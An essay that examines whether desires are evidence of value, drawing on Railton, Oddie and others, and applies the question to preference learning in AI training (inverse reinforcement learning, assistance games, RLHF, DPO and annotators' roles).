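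That is what happens in the rest of the story. Lonnie drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. Later he notices a 7-Up sign in a shop window, and because he knows the brand, he goes in and drinks two lukewarm bottles. His mood improves within hours. He buys more on the way back to his hotel, and by the next morning feels much better. When he falls ill on later trips, he looks for 7-Up or something like it, and eventually he wants clear drinks and dislikes milk whenever he feels that way. He may never find out that he was dehydrated.

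Another traveler, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear liquids from the start, and he recovers while Lonnie is still miserable. Tad may know about dehydration or may just be lucky. If he is lucky, his desire on the first evening is right and Lonnie's is wrong, but a stranger who knew nothing about dehydration would have no reason to trust one over the other. After a few more illnesses, the stranger would have a reason to trust Lonnie's desire for clear drinks, because it would have a record of helping him recover.

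Railton argues that humans must have some mechanism of this kind, because creatures whose wants never adjusted to their needs wouldn't have lasted long. He also calls it unreliable. People's wants can be very far from their interests at any given time, and many people live a normal lifespan without ever recognizing some of their most basic interests. Culture helps by letting people learn from other people's lives, but it can also teach them to want things that are bad for them.

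In the 1986 paper, Railton cautiously predicts that people should usually be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are, and that they should agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. He doesn't claim to have confirmed these predictions, but they suggest that desires are better evidence about what to drink on a hot day than about which profession to enter. A student may learn whether mathematics or philosophy suits him by taking courses in both, but few people get to try out two careers.

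### Two ways for a desire to go wrong

A desire on this model includes both an evaluation and a motive, and either can go wrong. The motive goes wrong when it doesn't match the evaluation, as when an addict craves a drug that no longer brings any pleasure, or when someone thinks warmly of a project but can't get started on it. Usually the two match. Researchers kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube and found that the dogs still strongly wanted food when they saw it. Since the dogs had no shortage of food to make up, Railton concludes that a favorable view of eating attracted them.

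The evaluation can also be out of proportion to the value of its object. Railton takes his examples from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which many philosophers read as saying that desires can be mistaken only through false beliefs. Hume observed that people prefer a trivial advantage now to a much greater one later, even when fully convinced that the later one is better. He also observed that anything people have long been used to "loses its value in our eyes", because they judge by comparison and overlook what is good in a thing unless some contrast brings it out.

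Experience affects these two errors very differently. It corrects the error caused by nearness too late. A woman who stays up watching videos enjoys them at once and feels tired eight hours later, after the enjoyment has strengthened her desire to watch. Hume's remedy was sympathy, which people can feel for their future selves as well as for others. If she can feel some of tomorrow's tiredness tonight, she gets part of the feedback in time to use it.

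Habituation is a harder problem for Railton because it distorts the experience that is supposed to correct desires. Suppose that living by the sea does a man as much good as ever, worth 8 on the earlier scale, but after ten years he hardly notices it and an ordinary day there feels like a 4. The update rule will pull his desire to stay down towards 4, and he may discover the mistake only after moving inland. So a longer-held desire isn't always more accurate, and someone assessing it would want to know whether the person has ever gone without the thing he desires.

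### Learning about means and learning about ends

Defenders of the usual view can explain the lawyer's case as a correction of her beliefs alone. On their account, she always wanted a satisfying life and believed that becoming a partner would give her one. When she found out that this belief was false, she lost the desire to be a partner because it depended on that belief.

Railton answers with Hume's remarks about nearness. If people can be fully convinced that a distant good is greater than a near one and still prefer the near one, correcting a belief doesn't always correct the desire, so desires must need some correction of their own. He adds that adults want things for their own sake that they didn't want as infants, so experience presumably affects ends as well as means. This shows that beliefs and desires can change separately, but not that they did in the lawyer's case, which fits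 either description.

The choice of description affects what her experience is evidence of. If she has learned only about means, then experience has not tested her wish for a satisfying life or the other ultimate ends that people pursue. People would learn from experience how to get what they want, but this would not support the claim that what they ultimately want is good.

Richard Chappell (not the Chappell who reviewed Oddie's book) presses this point against an earlier version of Railton's account in *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009). Suppose someone wants to try an exotic fruit because they expect a novel and pleasant taste. They seem to desire the taste, and any other fruit with such a taste would do as well. If instead someone wants a thing purely for itself and expects nothing further from it, getting it can't fall short of their expectations. For example, a woman might want to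 know how her grandfather died, simply in order to know. The truth is grim and gives her no satisfaction, but she still has the knowledge she wanted.

Richard Chappell suggests that Railton may have a looser connection in mind, in which people want something for its own sake but would in fact stop wanting it if it kept turning out badly. But such a change need not be learning. In the discussion below *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, he imagines a person who likes ice cream but gets a painful headache every time he eats it. The person develops an aversion to ice cream that persists even after he learns how to avoid the headaches. It feels to him as though he simply dislikes ice cream. Experience has changed what he wants, but his aversion no longer matches what eating ice cream would be like.

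Railton could reply that the expectation in a desire needn't concern some further benefit. The lawyer may have wanted to be a partner for its own sake, and pictured it as a good way to live. She is disappointed because living as a partner is worse than she pictured. This reply seems right for things that people live through, such as jobs, marriages and meals, but it helps little with the woman who wanted the truth about her grandfather. Even among things that people live through, the ice cream case is a problem, although further experience might cure the man's aversion if he could bring himself to eat some more.

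### What the feedback is about

If experience does correct desires for ends, we still need to say what it brings them closer to. Uku Tooming's *Desire's Own Reasons* starts from the difference between satisfying a desire and satisfying the person who has it. If you want a certain ice cream and get it, your desire is satisfied, but you may still be disappointed. Tooming holds that, by desires' own standard, a reason for a desire is whatever explains why getting its object would satisfy the person. For example, the warmth of a mushroom soup and the dill in it are reasons to want the soup if they explain why eating it would be satisfying.

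Tooming rejects the more ambitious standard that a desire is correct only if its object is good, because a standard for desires should involve considerations that can change desires directly. Ordinary people don't reliably come to want something more when they learn that it is good in itself, since many good things have nothing to do with them. But disappointment does tend to weaken desires. This argument concerns which standard governs how desires change, so it leaves open whether people ought to want what is good.

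Railton speaks of an expectation that the desired thing will be satisfying or beneficial, but Tooming sees no need to include benefit. This matters because something can be satisfying without benefiting anybody, as a successful insult can. If satisfaction alone corrects desires, a well-tested desire is good evidence that its object satisfies the person. Showing that the object is good for the person takes a further argument, and showing that it has value in general takes another. A bully's desire to be cruel would count as well tested if cruelty had never disappointed him. Tooming accepts that someone who enjoys causing harm may have a correct desire by this standard, but adds that he shouldn't have it.

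Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, instead takes the feedback to be about adaptive value, which is roughly how much a thing helps an organism survive and reproduce. He argues that pleasure represents this value, and that when people desire something, their mental picture of it already carries some pleasure. On this view desires can be correct or incorrect after all, because a thing may have more or less adaptive value than the desire represents it as having.

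In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues against a rival theory that treats a pleasant feeling as a command, "more of this!" Commands can't be accurate or inaccurate. They could still be evidence of value if they occurred more often in response to good things than to bad ones, just as a dog's barking can be evidence of a visitor without describing one.

If Carruthers is right, experience could make people's desires more accurate without bringing them closer to what is good. Outranking their neighbors may have helped people reproduce, but that doesn't make it good for them. Railton's own explanation of why feelings track welfare has a similar limit. He notes in the 1986 paper that most human evolution took place in circumstances unlike the present, and that people go on consuming more sugar even in societies that know it is a health hazard. A man who drinks a sweet soda every afternoon finds it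 as pleasant as he expected, so experience confirms his desire each day. Any harm comes years later, when he is unlikely to feel its connection to the soda.

In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) identifies a desire with a prediction by the brain's reward system that something will be rewarding. An earlier theory identified it with the system's treating the thing as a reward when it arrives. Pober's version fits Railton's model well, since outcomes can correct predictions. But even a correct prediction of reward is only as good a guide to welfare as reward itself. Reward is probably a fairly good guide for food, rest and company, but it is a poor one for sugar and gambling.

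### Outcomes that nobody lives to see

Many desires are never tested by experience. People can climb Everest for the first time only once. They may want their grandchildren to prosper after they are dead, or want a forest they will never visit to remain standing. Railton thinks experience can correct even quite abstract desires if the person can detect, perhaps indirectly, how reality differs from what they imagined. He claims to have shown only that such learning is possible in central cases.

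Tooming fills the gap with imagination. Before satisfying a desire, people can imagine what it would be like, and they may find the prospect appealing or off-putting. He cites experiments in which people who vividly imagined helping someone then reported being more willing to help, whether that person belonged to their own group or another. In other studies, food cravings grew when people imagined the food as appealing.

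These results show that imagination changes how strongly people want things, but not that it makes their desires more accurate, and Tooming grants that people often mispredict how satisfying something will be. The watch advertisement also works on the viewer's imagination. If he tests his desire by picturing himself wearing the watch, and that picture came from the advertisement, the imagined experience will match the inflated desire and won't correct it.

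Imagination can't test some desires even in principle. A man who hopes that future generations will flourish can imagine being there and finding it satisfying. But if he hopes that people will remember him after he dies, he can't imagine being there, because then he wouldn't be dead. The same problem arises if he wants a friend to do something without his ever knowing about it. Tooming suggests, somewhat speculatively, that when people are close, the satisfaction of one can come to regulate the desires of the other, so the friend's satisfaction would count, but this wouldn't help with desires about strangers.

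Railton's argument therefore gives the least support to desires about distant people and the far future. Such desires may be sound, but their credibility has to come from good arguments, reports from the people affected, or some other source besides a history of satisfaction. An observer can learn very little about how good an outcome in the year 2200 would be from how strongly someone hopes for it.

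### How things seem and how they turned out

Railton and Oddie give different reasons for trusting a desire. Oddie thinks a desire is evidence of value as soon as a person has it, because its object seems good to them. Railton thinks a desire becomes credible over time, as the person acts on it and finds their expectations met or disappointed. He also doubts that everything people want has to seem good to them, since things can excite or entice people in ways that "good" doesn't describe well.

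Oddie's and Railton's accounts differ on Radiowoman, whose desire to turn on radios came from a demon. On Oddie's account, her desire is evidence until she finds out about the demon. On Railton's, it deserves little trust on the first day, whether or not she knows where it came from. But if she listens to radios for a year and still wants them on because the music is consistently as good as she hoped, she has a reason to trust the desire even though a demon caused it.

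That is true only if the demon left her enjoyment alone. If he also made her feel satisfied whenever a radio came on, her year of listening did not test the desire. Railton's account works only if people can trust their satisfaction and disappointment to some degree, and these feelings are ways in which things seem good or bad to them. So he needs something like Oddie's claim that such appearances are evidence. Oddie, in turn, can treat a desire's history as information about how reliable it is, much as people trust their eyesight more after years of not bumping into things.

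A desire's history is evidence of value only if it is a history of expectations that experience could have disappointed. Radioman turns on every radio he can reach and gets nothing from it. Even if he had done this for a year, like Radiowoman, his record would be no evidence that anything about radios was good.

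## How learning methods turn choices into estimates of value

Checking a desire in Railton's way means finding out how things turned out for the person. A learning program often has only a record of what people picked. To get from that record to a score, engineers need a choice model, and a very common one is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) measures how consistently people pick the option with the higher score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Boltzmann rationality is its general form, which covers any number of options and makes the chance of picking each one proportional to exp(β × its score).

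If two options have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. As the gap between the scores grows, the chance of picking the higher-scoring option approaches 100%, so mistakes are common when the scores are close and rare when they are far apart. People pick at random whatever the scores are if β is 0, and almost always pick the higher-scoring option if β is very large.

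Suppose 70 out of 100 people pick answer A over answer B, and β is 1. A gap of 0 between the answers' scores would predict 50 picks for A, and a gap of 2 would predict 88. The gap that predicts 70 is the natural logarithm of 0.70 / 0.30, or about 0.85. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 100.85 and 100 fit as well as 0.85 and 0. The choices don't determine β either, since a β of 2 and a gap of 0.42 also predict 70. Setting β to 1 for everyone is fine if people are equally consistent, but if some choose less carefully than others, it gives their choices too much weight.

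To treat a desire for A as evidence that A is better than B, we need to know how often people want A when it is better and how often they want it when it isn't. In a choice model, both rates are assumed. Suppose A is either better than B by 0.85 or worse by 0.85. With a β of 1, people pick A 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, so one pick of A has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. With a β of 2 the ratio would be 5.4, and with a β of 0 it would be 1. By fixing β and the likely size of the gaps, engineers decide how strongly each choice counts as evidence, and they can do this without checking which option was really better.

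### Inverse reinforcement learning

One early method learned by watching what people do. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that a person behaves optimally and tries to recover the reward function they are maximizing, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Ng and Russell thought this could help machines learn skills from examples and could also show what natural systems, such as animals, are optimizing.

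The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behavior. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view, or want to avoid trucks. Even a function that gives every road a zero fits, because then no road is better than the one she takes. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the function that scores the observed behavior furthest above the alternatives. This method selects a function, but the driver may still care about something else.

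Later researchers dropped the assumption that people behave perfectly. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007) starts with a probability for each possible reward function and treats the person as "noisily expert", or Boltzmann-rational (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). Each action then raises the probability of the reward functions that would have made it likely.

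Suppose a program learning from the woman with the phone starts with even odds that another hour of videos is 1 point better or 1 point worse for her than sleep, and β is 1. When she picks the videos, the probability that they are better rises to 73%, because the formula gives that choice a 73% chance if they are better and 27% if they are worse. After four such nights, the probability is 98%. This arithmetic treats the nights as independent evidence, which they aren't if the app's autoplay influenced all four choices. The same program would also become nearly certain that Radioman values having radios on.

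Inverse reinforcement learning has had little visible influence on how companies train chatbots. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert notes that papers in that field seldom mention it, even though learning a reward model is closely related to it. Lambert attributes this mainly to how engineers arrived at a stable method.

### Assistance games

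Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the method assumes people act as they would if no robot were there, so it doesn't account for people changing their behavior to teach the robot.

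Their alternative is a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. What the person finds rewarding depends on a quantity written θ (theta). The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each value it might have. The two act in steps and see each other's actions. Because both receive the person's reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by making it easy to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current situation and its probabilities for θ.

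Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot then learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it maximizes expected value by making 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she is close to indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

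The same choice can be evidence of different things. Making one paperclip and one staple would suggest that someone working alone values them exactly equally, but if she is teaching a robot, it suggests only that her preference is too slight to justify making 90 of either. A program that uses the wrong model of why she chose will draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record of her choice.

In the original version of assistance games, the robot is uncertain about the person's goals, θ, but the person knows θ, and it never changes. Railton's law graduate doesn't fit this model, because she didn't know before making partner that the life wouldn't suit her. A robot that assumed she knew θ would have taken her long hours as strong evidence that she should be a partner, and helped her become one sooner.

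These games are still mostly a research topic because they are hard to solve. Early work used simple grid worlds and around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to about 10^400 possible goals. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), full planning is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone, though the paper gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

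*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies assistance games in which the person and the machine interact repeatedly. It gives efficient algorithms whose long-run reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computing problem that most experts think are different are actually the same.

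### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers use a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that its scores best predict which answer people will pick. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Each pick is relative to the answers on offer. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer may be wrong, as long as the other one was worse.

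Some developers ask people how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points. Lambert reports that they still reduce this to a record of which answer won before fitting the reward model. The gap between two answers' scores then depends on how often people agree, and is a poor measure of how much is at stake. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6. If 60% prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice, the gap is 0.41, even if the riskier advice could kill someone.

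Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, does without a separate reward model. It uses a mathematical link between a chatbot's scores and its behavior. If training rewards high scores but penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its earlier behavior, then the ideal result satisfies:

score of an answer = c × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The number c sets the weight of the penalty. The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when two of those answers are compared. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score and adjust the chatbot directly, so that preferred answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The unknown quantity is the same as before, but the score is now only implicit in the chatbot's probabilities.

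Suppose that before training, the chatbot was equally likely to give answers A and B, and that 70% of people prefer A. If c is 1, training ideally makes A 2.33 times as likely as B, which matches the 70–30 split among people. If c is 0.1, it ideally makes A nearly 4,800 times as likely, so the chatbot almost never gives B even though 30% of people prefer it. Using a reward model with the same penalty would ideally lead to the same result.

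Developers now offer this kind of training as a product. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that lets customers supply pairs of preferred and rejected responses and trains the model to make the preferred ones more likely.

This mathematics includes no concept of value. If people consistently picked the longer of two answers, a score based on length would fit their choices very well. The word "value" is also ambiguous. Lambert points out that it means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment, and that papers on human feedback don't always distinguish the two.

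Calling the score an estimate of value therefore assumes that people's choices depend on value roughly as the formula describes. Oddie and Railton give reasons to think desires are related to value, but neither gives a reason to expect this particular curve or any particular β. A person's choices alone also aren't enough to distinguish their goals from their biases.

### When people differ

If people choose A over B 70% of the time, everyone may find A slightly better but sometimes choose B by mistake, or 70% of people may always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits the first explanation, but the data would look the same in either case.

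*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing or which instructions they had. Hidden context can also vary within one person. The woman with the phone may prefer videos at eleven at night and sleep at eight in the morning, and a program that doesn't record the time will blend the two preferences.

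They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who would pick it over each of the alternatives. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A:

| Answer | Share of picks against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
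| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to both B and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a known failing of the Borda count. If the developers had left out C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A would have scored higher than B. The 60 people could also give A the highest score by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

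This result is a sensible compromise if A is only a little better than B for the 60 and terrible for the 40, but the comparisons don't show whether that is so. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students.

Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each from seeing the information, while the other 20% are low-income students who gain 20 points each. Including the information is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. If the low-income students gained only 1 point each, the comparisons would be the same, but leaving the information out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, because different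 benefits can produce the same comparisons, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

They also found that pooling works when the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option in the same way. The learned scores then normally rank the options by their average benefit. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to this, so collecting more comparisons helps with them. It wouldn't help the low-income students, because their preferences differ from the majority's on one particular subject.

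To see the effect in practice, they used a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the more harmless answer in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on all the data without information about which question people had been answering.

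Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the choices. In one version, ranking answers by the low end of their range cut the share of harmful preferences to 13%, but it also lowered accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions by two percentage points. This works when a cautious answer is the right one. It wouldn't obviously help in the Pell Grant case, where caution about what the majority dislikes would also mean leaving the information out.

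### Human comparisons in current training

Human comparisons are now one of several inputs to post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. It also lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve the company's models.

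Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, updated in July (Google, 2026), lists "human-preference data" as part of the post-training mix, along with examples of instructions and data for reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gave the same list in November 2025.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and this reasoning helps them follow its written policies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, conversations with users of its products, and material generated by other models. The summary doesn't mention human comparisons, but it is too general to show that OpenAI has stopped using them.

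European Union law requires such summaries, but most of those from large developers reveal little. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that grades the summaries from A+ to F, gives the one for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+.

Other models can also make the comparisons. Lambert says that many teams new to the method use AI feedback because human data is expensive, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of each was used to train the latest models. Where software can check an answer, developers may not need a judge. In mathematics, they can mark a correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected.

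These sources of training data don't all depend on desires being evidence of value. A proof is correct whether or not anyone wants it to be, so rewarding correct proofs requires only the judgment that they are worth having. Written principles express what their authors think is good after reflection. When a model compares answers in place of a person, its choices are evidence of value only if its training made them so, and that training relied on principles and human choices. Whether desires are evidence of value matters most when people compare answers that no program can check. In those cases, the role that annotators' judgments should have is also unsettled.

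A score can also be wrong when nobody's desires are at fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Those users had chosen a playful style, but in 76% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to favor answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, partly because developers reused some of the models' own answers as training examples.

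## Whether this justifies learning from other people's preferences

OpenAI's goblins came from a score that rewarded the wrong thing. Suppose instead that a reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. Someone who wants to justify training a machine to raise its scores might argue like this:

1. Desires are evidence of value.
2. People's choices reveal their desires.
3. So people's choices are evidence of value.
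4. So a machine should learn what to pursue from people's choices.

Although each step in the argument seems small, its subject changes from a person who learns what is good from her own desires to a company that decides what to give millions of people by looking at what other people picked.

### Whose evidence a desire is

On Oddie's account, if a walk in the hills seems good to a man, he has some reason to think it would be good. The walk doesn't seem good to his neighbor, who hates walking, so all she has to go on is that he wants to take it.

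The philosopher Michael Huemer defends the general principle behind Oddie's argument under the name "phenomenal conservatism". In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, if something seems to a person to be so, and she has no defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. She doesn't have to show that her appearances are reliable. But the principle doesn't justify anyone else in believing it.

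A doctor who had no idea whether a thermometer worked would learn nothing from a high reading. An observer is in the same position with someone else's desire, so the neighbor needs some reason to think that desires like the man's are reliable, even if the man himself needs no such reason.

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives on which the belief would be false and everything would appear the same. A course handout, *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), gives an example. While Jack is asleep, experimenters pick one of three cards at random. Depending on the card, they replace his hands with fakes, leave his hands alone, or cut them off and leave the stumps. Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets, so the probability that he doesn't have fake hands is 2/3. Then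 he lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. That rules out the stumps, and the probability that he doesn't have fake hands falls to 1/2.

What Jack sees supports the belief that his hands are real, raising its probability from 1/3 to 1/2. But it raises the probability that they are fake by the same amount. Fake hands would look the same, so he can't use their appearance to rule out fakes.

The same arithmetic applies to the woman with the phone. Suppose an observer starts with three equally likely possibilities: another hour of videos would do her good and she wants it, it would do her no good but the feed has made her want it, or it would do her no good and she doesn't want it. When the observer learns that she wants it, the first two possibilities rise to 1/2 each. Her desire is equally strong evidence that the hour would do her good and that the feed has made her want it. To become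 more confident that it would do her good, the observer needs a separate reason to doubt the feed's influence, such as that she had planned to watch a particular video before she opened the app.

Moretti rejects White's objection. In *In defence of dogmatism*, he argues that experience can give people justification that doesn't rest on independent justification for anything else. In *The Bayesian Objection*, he replies that White's objection represents this kind of justification in probabilities in an implausible way, and he treats separately the justification that comes from believing that one has a certain appearance. If Moretti is right, the man can trust his desire for a walk by default. But this doesn't help his neighbor, because her evidence is a belief that someone has a certain appearance, and White's arithmetic suits such beliefs well.

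A defender could appeal to consistency. If people may trust their own desires by default, and other people are much like them, it seems arbitrary to give other people's desires no weight. This is a fair reason to give a stranger's desires some credit. But it relies on similarity to show that other people's desires are probably about as reliable as one's own, and the neighbor has good reason to doubt that she and the man are similar when it comes to walking.

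Observers can apply Railton's account more easily. He trusts a desire because of its history, which other people can inspect, as a stranger could with Lonnie's desire for clear drinks. Engineers could collect the same kind of history by recording what people chose, how it turned out for them, and whether they chose it again.

Most comparison data includes no such record. Suppose an annotator, whose job is to compare a chatbot's answers, sees two exercise plans for back pain and prefers one. She may never have had back pain, she won't follow either plan, and nobody will tell her whether the one she picked helped. If she is a physiotherapist, her preference may be excellent evidence because of what she learned from her patients. Railton's account gives no particular reason to trust the same preference in an annotator who has never treated or had back pain.

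### From desires to choices

Even if desires are a good guide to value and choices are a good guide to desires, choices may be a poor guide to value. Suppose a woman has 100 desires in a week, 70 of them for things that would be good for her. Her phone can satisfy 20 of them at a tap, but only 8 of those 20 are for good things. Every tap reveals a real desire, but most of what she taps isn't good for her. Software that records only the taps will give a misleading picture of her desires.

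Even if the recorded choices are a fair sample, they are weaker evidence than the desires behind them. In the earlier hypothetical case, people wanted option A in 70% of the cases where it was better and 40% of the cases where it wasn't. Suppose 80% of those who want A pick it, and 30% of those who don't want it pick it anyway because they are in a hurry or misread a label. People then pick A in 65% of the cases where it is better and 50% of the cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.3, so a pick raises the probability that A is better from 50% to only about 57%.

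Some choices don't reveal a desire. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual reward functions assume people have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. But people can hold values that they don't know how to trade off. An annotator might compare two answers to a man whose business is failing, one kinder and the other more candid, and think neither is better overall. The form still requires her to pick one. If a hundred annotators in her position split 55 to 45, the reward model will give one answer a slightly higher score, even though none of them thought it was better.

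### What the evidence is about

The best-developed account of preferences as evidence comes from welfare economics. It holds that people's preferences indicate their welfare if they are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Hausman and McPherson were writing about cost-benefit analysis, in which economists assess a policy partly by how much people would be willing to pay for its effects. They think the account lets economists keep using preferences without adopting any philosophical theory of welfare.

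Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, doubts that economists can stay so neutral and, like Sarch, thinks it is hard to show that preferences are reliable without relying on some theory of welfare. Hausman's account also seems to apply to rather few cases, and he acknowledged in 2016 that its conditions, taken together, "are often not met".

When annotators compare answers, the condition about self-interest usually fails. A woman who compares two replies to a stranger's question about a tenancy dispute has no stake in the dispute, so her choice isn't evidence of what is good for her. It may be evidence of what is good for the stranger, but how strong that evidence is depends on what she knows about tenancy law and about people in the stranger's position. On Oddie's broad account she may still have a desire, since it seems better to her that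 the stranger get one reply than the other, but she is far removed from the stranger's situation.

A user who picks between two answers to her own question is closer to the case Hausman and McPherson have in mind, because she cares how things turn out for her. But she may have asked the question because she isn't a good judge of the answer.

One way to deal with mistaken preferences is to work out what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. Many behavioral economists favor this approach, and Hausman endorsed it in 2012. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes it for treating each person as having a rational agent inside, whose preferences only need to be uncovered. The woman who wants to watch videos at eleven at night, and at eight in the morning wishes she had slept, may not have a single underlying preference.

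Fumagalli replies that inconsistent preferences can still narrow down the possibilities. Suppose the woman would pay anything from $2 to $6 for an evening of videos, depending on how someone asks her. An observer can reasonably conclude that the evening is worth more than $1 and less than $10 to her, but can't tell whether it is worth $4.

Fumagalli holds that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, the ones people can form from accurate information and careful thought. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, went further and held that the "ultimate criterion" of what is good for someone can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". Such theories are appealing partly because it is hard to see how anyone could benefit from things they will never care about.

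On theories of this kind, developers would only have to find out what people prefer, or would prefer if they were informed, without showing that these preferences are reliable signs of some further good. But the benefit goes to the people whose preferences are satisfied, so a chatbot trained to suit annotators benefits users only so far as their preferences match the annotators'. It may not benefit the annotators either, since they will never see most of the conversations. Heathwood quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who found it hard to see how satisfying a desire about something so remote could make a person's own life go better.

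### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely say what role annotators' judgments are supposed to play, and distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about something, or have authority to decide how the system should behave.

Take a joke about a religion. An annotator who extends the designers' judgment tries to guess whether they would accept it. An annotator who provides evidence reports whether the joke is harmful, or whether a certain community would find it offensive. An annotator with authority helps decide whether the chatbot should tell such jokes, as a member of what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Coyne argues that developers should recruit, instruct and check annotators differently in each case:

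| Role of annotators | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers, or with other annotators' | A yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with one another | A yes or no is usually enough |
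| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random and representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't expect agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose 60 annotators out of 100 object to the joke. If their job was to extend the designers' judgment, some of them guessed wrong, and the designers can overrule the whole group. If they were giving evidence about whether the joke is harmful, the 40 who didn't object are probably mistaken. If they were a sample of a community, nobody made a mistake, and the split is what the developers wanted to know. If they had authority over the decision, the 40 were outvoted.

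Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, as a case of extension. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. When choosing annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff.

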